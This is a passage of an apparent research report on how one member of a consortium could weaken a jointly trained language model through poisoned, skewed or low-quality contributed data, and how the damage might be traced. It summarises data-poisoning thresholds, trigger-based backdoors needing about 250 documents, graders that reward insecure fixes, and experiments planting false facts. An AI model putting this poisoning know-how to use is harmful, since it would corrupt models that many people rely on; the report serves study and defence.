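# Degrading a jointly trained AI model through contributed data, and tracing the damage to its source

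## What a joint model is and how contributed data could weaken it

A joint model is an AI model that several states or institutions train together, each supplying data, staff or computing power. This report concerns large language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous collection of examples and in doing so acquire the ability to answer questions, write software or analyse a network intrusion. Their abilities depend heavily on their training data. Members who pool data get a model they might not have been able to build alone, but part of its ability depends on text that other members chose.

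The training data a member supplies is called its contribution. The project's engineers gather the contributions, remove duplicates and unusable text, set the proportions of each subject and source (the data mixture), and train a single model on the result. Every member then uses that model, with any weaknesses the pooled data caused.

One member might want its partners to have a weaker model in some field, such as cyber defence or a particular science, while appearing to cooperate. It might try to achieve this by contributing capability-degrading data, which is training data that lowers a model's ability in a field whenever the field comes up, with no secret signal needed. The saboteur would receive the weakened model too, but it could train a better one at home on the material it held back.

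### Projects under way

States have started to build institutions where this could matter. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a research laboratory that pools public computing capacity and private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory will work on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), starting in the second quarter of 2027 with over €1 billion in initial funding. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a larger joint European laboratory, costing €30–35 billion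 over its first three years. Outside Europe, the AI Alliance (2026) announced in June that India's BharatGen would anchor the country's part in Project Tapestry, a coalition that aims to develop frontier AI across borders.

Latin America already has a model trained on pooled data. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates Latam-GPT, which has around 50 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) reports a corpus of over eight terabytes of text from more than 30 institutions, including court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. By the launch in February 2026, more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists in eight countries supported the project, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional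 AI sovereignty* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports funding of $550,000, most of it from a regional development bank. CENIA built on an existing model, Llama 3, so the regional text modifies abilities the model already had. A model trained from scratch would depend on its members' data for much more of its ability.

### A real contribution: the ROOTS corpus

The best-documented pooled corpus is ROOTS, which was built to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, a one-year research collaboration that began in May 2021, brought together more than a thousand researchers from 60 countries and over 250 institutions to train the model on a French public supercomputer. Its members were researchers, not governments, but they faced the same practical job of combining many parties' data into one training set. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023)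 describes the resulting 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

Contributors chose 62% of that text. In a series of hackathons, regional research communities such as Masakhane and LatinX in AI entered sources for their own languages into a shared catalogue, which grew to 252 entries. Participants separately proposed 456 websites. A contribution was a named dataset with a language and an origin, such as a crawl of Catalan government pages, a French archive of research papers, a collection of Vietnamese news, or the parallel texts of the United Nations. The remaining 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web pages. The team added it partly because the community sources provided about a third less data than the team needed to use its computing budget.

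Native speakers then used a visual tool to choose the cleaning steps for each dataset and to set the filter cutoffs for web pages in 13 languages. The web filters removed pages with too much repetition, too many special characters, too few words, or text that a simple statistical model scored as improbable. They discarded 5.2% of the Basque pages and 48.8% of the Bengali ones. These choices have large effects. In one dataset, an early version of the cleaning steps left 7 megabytes of text. After contributors noticed that it was deleting good material, a revised version left 134 megabytes. A member that helps clean the pooled data therefore has some influence over what is kept, as well as over what it contributes.

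Laurençon and colleagues also gave each document in the community-chosen part of the corpus a metadata field with enough information to trace it to its original source, even years later.

### What members could supply at each stage

Engineers usually train a language model in three stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model processes web pages, books, papers and code, and training adjusts its parameters so that it better predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one). ROOTS was a pretraining corpus. At this stage, a member supplies large volumes of text, such as a national library's scans, a university repository or an archive of public records.

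Mid-training comes next, using a more selective dataset that is typically smaller than the pretraining set and larger than the post-training set. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and proposes one: an intermediate phase that keeps some general text but uses more specialised data than pretraining, often code, mathematics or material in the form of instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose as strengthening specified abilities, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, without losing the general ones. *OctoThinker* (2025) also lists extending a model to new subjects and languages, and preparing it for the next stage.

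*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a recent open model, calls mid-training "capability-oriented continued pre-training" and divides it into three phases with progressively longer documents. Text repeated from pretraining makes up 13% of the mixture in the first phase and 9% in the last. Most of the mid-training data is therefore newly selected, with an emphasis on code, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. A state with strong research institutes would have plenty of suitable material to contribute, such as annotated incident reports or worked chemistry problems. The same thousand documents also make up a larger share of a mid-training set than of a pretraining corpus, though whether share or number matters more is a separate question.

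Post-training shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example requests. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another model that applies a marking scheme, or a person. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, lists both steps in its account of training its models. They come after data preparation and the main training run of a model with 32 billion parameters.

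A member could supply example answers, tasks or graders. Graders contain little or no knowledge of the field themselves, but they determine which of the model's attempts count as successes. For example, a task might ask the model to repair a security flaw in a program, while its grader checks only whether the program still runs. Even if the task description is flawless, training will reward every attempt that leaves the flaw in place, as long as the program runs. An engineer could also write that grader by accident, which makes sabotage hard to distinguish from a mistake.

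### Three routes to a weaker model

Low-quality data is text from which a model learns little, because it is garbled, repetitive, out of date or padded. It may crowd out better material or give the model poor text to imitate. In cyber defence, a member might fill its share of the pool with thousands of near-identical product bulletins. The model would then process a lot of security text but learn very little about how to investigate an intrusion. Of the three routes, this one looks most like the ordinary flaws of web text, which the ROOTS filters for repetition and stray characters are meant to deal with.

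Subtly wrong data reads like competent work but contains errors. For example, well-written incident reports could consistently name the wrong cause for one type of intrusion, so that the model learns to misdiagnose it. The filters that Laurençon and colleagues describe measure the form of a text, so a false statement in good prose can pass them. Syntax checks on code have a similar limitation. When the team ran them on 500,000 samples, only 1% of the Python files and 2% of the PHP files failed, but these checks test whether a computer can parse the code, not whether it is secure.

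In a skewed mixture, the member contributes only sound documents but leaves a field thin. For example, a state with long records of attacks on power-grid control systems might contribute only its material on office networks. The resulting model might handle everyday security questions well and do badly on power grids, and an auditor who read every contributed page would find nothing false. This works only if the other members cannot fill the gap, so it depends on how concentrated the knowledge is. The ROOTS corpus is an extreme example of concentration, with about 485 gigabytes of English and 170 kilobytes of Chi Tumbuka, a southern African language for which the published list of community sources has a single entry, Wikipedia.

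Gaps also arise by accident. A bug in the ROOTS pipeline restricted the code collection to files under the GPL, a family of open-source licences. Any consortium that finds a field missing from its data will have to consider such explanations before it suspects a partner. Withholding good reports is also less culpable than handing over falsified ones, because states have ordinary reasons to keep records of attacks on their power grids private.

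### Sabotage, subversion and the backdoor

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, separates two aims an attacker might have. Model sabotage degrades what the model can do, by making it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation or wasteful of computing power. Model subversion plants behaviour that advances the attacker's interests. The report's examples of subversion are systematic political bias, backdoors and "secret loyalties", where a model schemes on the attacker's behalf across many situations. Data that degrades capability belongs under sabotage, but the two categories can overlap. Making a model always write insecure code for everyone, for instance, makes it a worse programmer and may also serve a foreign intelligence service.

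A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it identifies a certain visual marker on the battlefield, and then fails to engage the target. Testers who do not know about the marker would see the drone working normally.

Unlike a backdoor, capability-degrading data weakens the model on every relevant question, so a tester who asks enough good questions in the right field ought to notice. But the tester will find no trigger, which would be strong evidence that somebody had tampered with the model deliberately. In an earlier blog post, Banerjee suggests that a developer with tamper-proof training data could run the whole dataset back through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which would expose a backdoor and its trigger together. This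 method has no obvious equivalent for a model that is merely mediocre at intrusion analysis, because mediocrity has many possible causes.

Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage "relatively straightforward to detect through performance monitoring and capability benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule. They also think political bias is easy to find, because it shows up consistently and evaluators can uncover it by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics. The same reasoning should apply to lost ability, and it seems right for a crude attack that made a model worse at everything. They therefore focus mostly on subversion, and they treat sabotage by states as unlikely for now but plausible as AI becomes central to weapons.

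The blog post is more guarded. Banerjee calls sabotage only "somewhat easier to detect", and he concedes in a footnote that some attacks could hurt real-world performance without lowering benchmark scores, and that even when a score drops, the source of the damage may be hard to find. Both problems are serious for a joint model. A score can show damage only when it is compared with something, usually an earlier model's score or a prediction, and a new consortium's first model has no predecessor. Benchmarks also contain errors. The claim that sabotage is easy to detect is best treated as a hypothesis, which the experiments on poisoned and missing data can test.

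Membership also gives an attacker more direct access to the training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe planting text on the public internet as "spray and pray", because an outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended influence. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs an insider to tamper with it, and they think developers may check that data less strictly. A member of a joint project is already an insider. It hands over its data directly and may sit on the committee that sets the filters. However, it submits that data under its own name, while someone who plants text on a website can stay anonymous.

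### The question in four parts

Whether a member could quietly weaken a joint model involves four questions, and answering yes to one does not answer the next.

One member's data may not be enough to weaken a joint model. It is only a fraction of the pool, and sound data from other members may outweigh it or fill its gaps.

The damage may be hard to confine to one field, because abilities in a language model overlap. Data that harms intrusion analysis might also harm programming in general, and the sabotage would then be harder to hide because the model would no longer look healthy outside the targeted field.

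Whether anyone would notice the damage depends on whether they test the affected field closely enough, and on whether the drop in performance is large enough to stand out from the usual variation between models. Most benchmarks would not detect a weakness confined to a narrow field.

Even if the members agree that their model is worse at cyber defence than it should be, they still have to connect the shortfall to particular data, and that data to a particular member. If they mean to accuse that member, they also have to show that it intended the harm. Good records help connect data to a member, but they have limits. The ROOTS team, for example, found that several of its scientific collections overlapped, and it removed duplicates across sources. When two members supply the same paper and the engineers keep one copy, the remaining record may name only one of them.

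## Theory: how much one contributor's data can change

A language model learns a specialised subject mostly from text about that subject. A member's ability to weaken the model in one subject therefore depends on how much of the text on that subject the member supplies. The member's share of the whole corpus can be a misleading measure of that ability.

### A small share of the corpus, a large share of a field

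Suppose a consortium trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, and 1% of them, or 100 billion, concern cyber defence. One member contributes 40 billion tokens, all of them about cyber defence. It supplies 40% of the text on that subject, but it might look negligible in a list of contributors ranked by size because its tokens are only 0.4% of the corpus.

The same arithmetic applies to narrower subjects. If 1 billion of those tokens concern attacks on power grids, the member can supply 90% of the training data on that subject with 0.009% of the corpus. Real mixtures also give valuable sources very small shares. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 95% of the pretraining tokens for OLMo 2, an open model family, came from the web, and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia.

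This reasoning assumes that ability in a field comes mainly from data on that field. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Data Mixing Laws*, using the Pile, a public collection of text that they grouped into five broad categories such as academic writing, prose and dialogue. They estimated how much training on each category helped a model predict text in every other. Most pairs of categories had little effect on each other, and performance on a category depended mainly on its own data. Among the exceptions, dialogue helped with internet text, while code and mathematics made prose slightly harder to learn.

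*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) proposes that fields share a "head" of common skills, such as grammar, logic and arithmetic, and that each field also has its own "tail" of rare, specialised skills. The model learns the head from every member's text, so one member can change it little, but it may learn a field's tail from a single member's text. If the theory is right, bad data on intrusion analysis could damage specialised knowledge and leave general reasoning mostly intact.

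### What happens when a field gets thinner

A data mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss on a field from the data mixture. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Ye and colleagues' version, one of the earliest, is:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on field i, and r₁ to rₘ are the shares of the m fields in the mixture. The constant cᵢ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ scales the rest. Each tᵢⱼ describes the effect of field j's data on field i. A negative value means the data helps.

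To find the constants, engineers train small models on several mixtures and measure the losses. Ye and colleagues did this with 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages, fitting the formula to 24 of them and predicting the losses for the other eight. The average error for code was 0.037, against 0.876 for random guesses. *Aioli* (2024) also found a close fit across six sets of data, with an R² of 0.991 (1 is a perfect fit).

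The exponential law fits worse with more fields. Dai and Zheng compared several formulas on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 fields. The exponential law had an average error of 6.99%, and their own formula had 1.53%. Their formula accounts for the fields sharing the model's limited capacity, so the loss on one field depends on how much capacity all the others need. It also accounts for the model learning each skill more accurately as it sees more examples, by adding a term of the form A(Dh)⁻ᵃ, where D is the total number of tokens, h is the field's share, and A and a are constants.

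The predicted effect of withholding data depends heavily on the formula. Suppose the member in the example withholds its 40 billion tokens and the engineers fill the space with other subjects, so that cyber defence falls from 1% of the corpus to 0.6%. Under the exponential law, the reducible part of the loss rises by only about 2%, even with a strong coefficient of −5. In Dai and Zheng's formula, the term for the amount of data rises by about 17% if a is 0.3. Both constants are invented for illustration, but the contrast comes from the shapes of the curves, because the exponential is almost flat near a share of zero and the power law is steep there. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws because they go to infinity at a share of zero, but their three-field experiment included no shares between zero and 12.5%, so it did not test a field with 1% of the corpus.

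Several other problems limit these predictions:

- A field's own share may not be enough to predict its loss. *RegMix* (2024) found a simple relationship for a mathematics dataset but more complicated ones for most fields.
- The best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) notes that the exponential law needs a further term to extrapolate to larger models. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* includes model size and token count directly.
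- Scarce data gets repeated, and small trials often repeat it less than the full run does. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, used a short trial to predict the best share of web text for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. The prediction was off by 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they matched the amount of repetition, the error fell to 0.10.
- Smooth formulas can miss sudden changes, because below some critical share a model may learn almost nothing from a source, as Gu and colleagues found.

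Mixing laws also assume that the quality of each field's data is fixed. If the member replaces 40 billion tokens of sound incident reports with false ones, rather than withholding them, the shares stay the same, and so does the predicted loss. Engineers could treat each member's contribution as a separate field with its own coefficients, but they would have to train extra models to estimate those coefficients.

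### The contamination model

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, provides a simple way to reason about false contributions. In the 1960s the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model in which each observation comes from a sound distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) writes the combined data as:

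(1 − ε)P + εQ

Collecting more data does not eliminate the error this causes. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows that the squared error in estimating an average is at least the larger of p/n and ε², up to a constant factor, where p is the number of quantities to estimate, n is the number of observations, and ε is the contaminated fraction of the data. More observations shrink p/n but not ε². If every member of a consortium doubled its contribution, a member with 40% of a field would still have 40%, so ε² would not change.

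The limit exists because two different distributions can produce identical data once somebody has corrupted part of it. Statisticians measure the gap between two distributions by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a share ε of the data is corrupted, no method can reliably tell apart two uncorrupted distributions whose distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). For a member with 0.4% of the data, this threshold is about 0.004, so its bad data could hide only a slight difference. For a member with 40%, it is 0.67. At 50% it reaches 1, and the bad data could make any two distributions look the same.

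These results describe the worst possible attack on the best possible method. Ordinary training, which has no special protection against bad data, might do worse, and a real saboteur might do far less harm than the mathematics allows. The limits also depend on assumptions about the sound data. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) points out that without such assumptions, no method can recover even the average.

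A consortium differs from Huber's setting in two ways. It may know who supplied each document, so it can compare what different members say about the same subject. Its members can also withhold their best material, which Huber's model does not cover because it concerns bad observations mixed in with good ones.

### Scattered and consistent errors

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, including the false parts. If 60% of the documents that answer a question are right and 40% are wrong, a model that reproduced those frequencies would give the right answer a probability of 60%.

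The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. If 40% of the documents are wrong and are split evenly among ten different answers, each wrong answer gets 4% and the right answer gets 60%. Even if 80% were wrong, the right answer would still be the most common, with 20% against 8% for each wrong one. But if the wrong documents all agree, the false answer becomes the most common as soon as it passes 50%. Similarly, when numbers are averaged, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but errors in one direction do not.

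Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour the truth beyond this effect of split votes. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others every error came from a single false rule for that type of problem. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution that the generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%.

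At 86 million parameters, the correct solution scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against a consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the length of the answers. The contrast persisted up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the figures were 56.6% and 49.3%. The difference was larger when the 86-million-parameter models had to write out answers themselves. Those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on consistent errors. Part of that gap comes from vote splitting.

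When the errors were consistent, the model's preference depended mostly on how often the false rule appeared. It preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of comparisons when 80% did. A member with 40% of a field's data would therefore struggle to overturn an answer that its partners also cover well, but would find it much easier to change answers to questions that only it covers.

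Krestnikov's evidence comes mostly from artificial mathematics, and he withdrew several earlier claims, including one that models reject complicated false rules more strongly than simple ones. Consistency usually helps an error survive in these experiments, but the correct answer prevailed over one consistent false rule, with 55.6%, and he has no firm explanation for this.

### How much poison it takes to reach a worse model

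Untargeted (often called "indiscriminate") poisoning means adding bad training data to lower a model's general accuracy, with no trigger. Researchers have mostly studied it in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) derived upper and lower bounds on the number of bad examples an attacker needs to produce a particular worse model. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) found an easily calculated threshold.

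Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and training settles where the pushes balance. If an attacker wants a specific bad set of parameters, w, the clean data will push away from it, and the poison must cancel that push:

(1 − λ)g(μ) + λg(ν) = 0

Here g(μ) is the average push of the clean data at w, g(ν) is the average push of the poison, and λ is the poison's share of the combined data. In many common classifiers, there is a limit to how hard a single example can push in the relevant direction, so the poison must make up a minimum share of the data. Below that threshold, no poison can make w the result of training. Least-squares regression, which fits a line to numbers, has no such limit on the push, so in theory any amount of poison is enough.

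Lu and colleagues calculated thresholds for five image classifiers and then measured the damage from their own attack. They give the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the clean data, so 100% means equal amounts of each.

| Classifier and image set | Clean accuracy | Threshold (poison ÷ clean) | Points lost at 3% poison | At 10% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92% | 1.15 | 23 | 64 | 67 |
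| Simple neural network, MNIST | 98% | 2.48 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99% | 0.98 | 10 | 20 | 24 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 1.29 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 67% | 1.08 | 13 | 16 | 20 |

To reach the chosen bad model, the attacker would need to contribute roughly half to 70% of the combined data. A member with 40% of a field's data has a ratio of 0.67 (40/60), which is below every threshold in the table. That member could still do damage, because each threshold applies only to one exact set of parameters. Much smaller amounts of poison led to other bad models, and 3% lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 14 points.

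There are good reasons not to apply these figures to a jointly trained language model. Lu and colleagues optimised their poison against the clean data, and some of it fell outside the range of normal images. For the convolutional network at 3% poison, keeping the images within that range reduced the drop in accuracy from 9.6 points to 5.9, and a defence that removes outliers reduced it to 4.4. An earlier attack with the same amount of poison had lowered that network's accuracy by only 1.1 points. In addition, crossing the threshold may not be enough for a neural network, though it is necessary.

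Some tasks resist poisoning better than others. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that linear classifiers can withstand poisoning when the categories are well separated and the attacker has few kinds of example to choose from. By analogy, a consortium could limit the damage by restricting what members can submit, although filters that check only the form of the data, like those used for ROOTS, would not be enough.

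### Why 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Results for backdoors look very different. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training data. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise wrote normally. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest models' training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

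They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis that is consistent with this. In a simple model that cannot learn new features, an attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong, but only about three times as strong if the model can learn them.

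The figure of 250 is specific to the behaviours that Souly and colleagues tested. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors in a model that operates software tools. Across 161 training runs, the model never learned a backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the most complex trigger required ten pieces of text to appear together, and in most runs the model failed to learn it even from 10,000 examples. Souly and colleagues had left open whether harder behaviours need more data, and these results suggest that they do.

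### Does the fixed number apply without a trigger?

Souly and colleagues' result probably does not extend to degrading a model's ability across a whole field. Clean text never contains the trigger, so the model learns what should follow it entirely from the attacker, and more clean text adds no counterexamples. Data meant to degrade a capability, by contrast, has to compete with sound data about the same questions. At the average length of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, the 100 billion tokens on cyber defence would make up about 60 million documents, and 250 false ones would be one in 240,000.

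The backdoor experiments support this distinction. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned fine-tuned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned ones. In Seddik and Seddik's analysis, the change in accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to the square of the poison's share, so a small share has almost no effect. This helps an attacker keep a backdoor hidden, but it doesn't help one who wants to make the model worse at ordinary questions.

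The fixed number is more plausible for subjects that few others write about. If the pool contains 50 sound documents on a particular industrial controller and a member adds 250 false ones, the member has supplied 83% of the text on it. The controller's name then works much like a trigger, except that any engineer who asks about the device will set it off. To weaken a whole field, the member would have to do this for many subjects. If 250 documents were enough for each of 10,000 subjects, the member would need about 4 billion tokens, or a tenth of its contribution in the example.

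The stage of training also matters, because a few hundred bad examples may face less competition from sound ones in the smaller datasets used for mid-training and post-training. Even there, the number of sound examples on the same questions should affect the result. Researchers could test this by using bad data that has no trigger, keeping it the same across runs, and adding sound data on the same subject. If competition works as described here, the added data should reduce the damage, but it should leave a backdoor almost unchanged.

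## Experiments with subtly wrong data

Subtly wrong training data can teach a model a false claim, for instance that a certain pattern in a network log comes from a routine software update. It can also make the model lose a skill, such as working out from a log what an intruder did. Losing a skill does wider harm, because it affects the model's work across the whole field and not only the questions that depend on one claim. Most experiments have planted false claims, probably because these are easy to write and test for.

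Most experimenters also added the wrong data to a finished model, through fine-tuning or further pretraining-style training. The model's existing sound knowledge makes it harder to damage, but the wrong data comes last and often makes up a large share of the new text, which makes damage easier. The doses in these experiments therefore do not translate directly into doses for a pretraining corpus.

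### False facts and the decisions built on them

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught eight language models false capital cities, such as Berlin for France, and tested whether the models acted on them. For comparison, they trained matched controls, which are models trained identically except that sound data replaces the suspect data. In these controls, the added sentences named the true capital.

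The experiments used a large amount of false data. In the runs with the smallest models, the training data included 1,000 false statements and 465 true ones about the capital of each of 11 countries. The false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens.

The direct test compared the probabilities each model assigned to the true and the false capital as the ending of a sentence. On average, the false capital was more probable in 95.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

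The second test was a guessing game. Each round used eight cards with a city on each, including the true capital and the false one. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted the seven answers, so any change in the picks had to come from the model's answers. The number after each model's name below is its size in billions of parameters.

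| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | Rise in false picks in the game, against control | Game accuracy, true training | Game accuracy, false training | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 14.4 points | 56.5% | 34.4% | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 4.0 | 88.7% | 85.1% | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 3.1 | 91.4% | 87.6% | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 4.4 | 84.7% | 79.2% | 5.5 |
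| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.7 | 95.8% | 88.4% | 7.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 10.3 | 88.1% | 61.7% | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 2.4 | 99.4% | 96.1% | 3.3 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 3.8 | 84.2% | 78.9% | 5.3 |

The models almost always chose the false capital when tested directly, but their false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 points. The game's rule explains part of this gap, but not all of it, because it can correct one wrong answer in seven. Even on a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the false one in only 42.4% of rounds, compared with about 28% for models trained on true statements.

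The direct test is also limited because it compares only two candidates and does not record what the model would write. In a separate run with fewer false statements, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the false capital for all 12 countries tested. When asked to name only the city, it gave the false capital for between one and six countries, depending on how strictly Tian and Rizoiu marked the answers. When asked for a full sentence, it gave the false capital for 11.

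Accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. The drop was larger than the rise in false picks in every model except Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was slightly smaller. A model that has learned both capitals may answer some questions for the true one and others for the false one, and the best match for this mixture can be a third city. The smallest model showed this pattern, with accuracy falling from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions whose answers differ between the two capitals but rising slightly on questions with the same answer for both. In a lower-dose run with Gemma, accuracy fell on both kinds of question, by 13 and 19 points. The training seems to have damaged Gemma's general ability to answer such questions, which is closer to a lost skill than to a false belief.

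Models sometimes passed the direct test on a fact but still made wrong decisions that depended on it. When Tian and Rizoiu halved the number of false statements to 500, the two smallest Qwen models each kept the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the smallest model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the pick switched from the true capital to the false one. Two models trained on true statements differed from each other in this way in only about three rounds. The false statements had shifted the probabilities for every country, but some true capitals remained slightly more probable than the false ones.

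The wording of a question also affects the answer. One poisoned model correctly gave the euro when asked for the currency used in France's capital. When asked to name the capital first, it answered London and then the pound. Across 231 such questions, the answer was the false city's currency or continent 63 times when the question asked for the capital first, and once when it asked for the answer alone. Very few of these questions passed the researchers' strictest checks, so the rates are uncertain. But false data may well affect a model more if it reasons in steps, because it states the false fact and then builds on it.

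### Why MMLU barely moved

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether planted falsehoods lowered a model's general performance. They taught one copy of Qwen3.5-9B that the capital of Spain is Beijing, and another that the spleen lies on the right side of the body. Each copy had a matched control. They measured general performance with MMLU, a widely used benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

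| Planted falsehood | MMLU before training | After true statements | After false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 77.35% | 73.28% | 72.97% |
| Position of the spleen | 77.35% | 69.56% | 69.35% |

Both poisoned copies perform much worse than the original model, but nearly all of the damage also appears in the controls, because narrow additional training makes a model forget other things even when every sentence is true. The drop attributable to the false statements is 0.31 points in one case and 0.21 in the other, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the controls, an auditor might have blamed the false anatomy for a loss of eight points.

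MMLU was also unlikely to detect these falsehoods because they could affect hardly any of its questions. Only six questions mention the spleen, and two of those ask where it is. The poisoned model chose the right answer to both in MMLU's multiple-choice format, even though it preferred the wrong location on all 12 of the researchers' own spatial questions.

Changes in the test or the training run moved the result by more than the falsehoods did in the main comparison. With five worked examples before each question, the Spain model scored 1.16 points below its control, a statistically clear loss. The researchers also repeated the training twice with different random seeds. One pair again differed by about a third of a point, but in the other the poisoned model beat its control by 10.4 points, because the control had done unusually badly. The falsehoods may therefore have done wider harm that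 the main MMLU comparison did not detect.

### A false story without its number

Planted facts are usually simple, but real misinformation often mixes several claims. Tian and Rizoiu therefore also used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police said 183 people had faced some form of legal action, and 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

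The researchers trained a small Qwen model (Qwen2.5-1.5B according to their appendix, Qwen3.5 according to their main text) on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. When asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings, the model described arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on unrelated text. Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson, and those ten produced 13 of the 15 false answers.

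Only seven of those 15 answers repeated the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so an auditor searching for the planted figure would have missed more than half of the false answers. A follow-up experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned arson arrests led to the false story in 58% of answers, even when they gave the correct figure of 24. The false story never appeared when the passages gave 183 but referred to charges.

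Decisions based on the model's replies did not improve as it forgot the exact number, 183. The researchers asked how many people had been charged and counted a decision as wrong if the reply exceeded a threshold of 50 or 100. During training, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 because the model still gave large numbers. Some of the errors had another cause, since 68 of 96 decisions were also wrong after training on unrelated text.

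If a member's incident reports blamed the wrong cause, checking the finished model for a particular false detail might likewise find nothing, even if the model kept blaming that cause.

### Medical misinformation in pretraining

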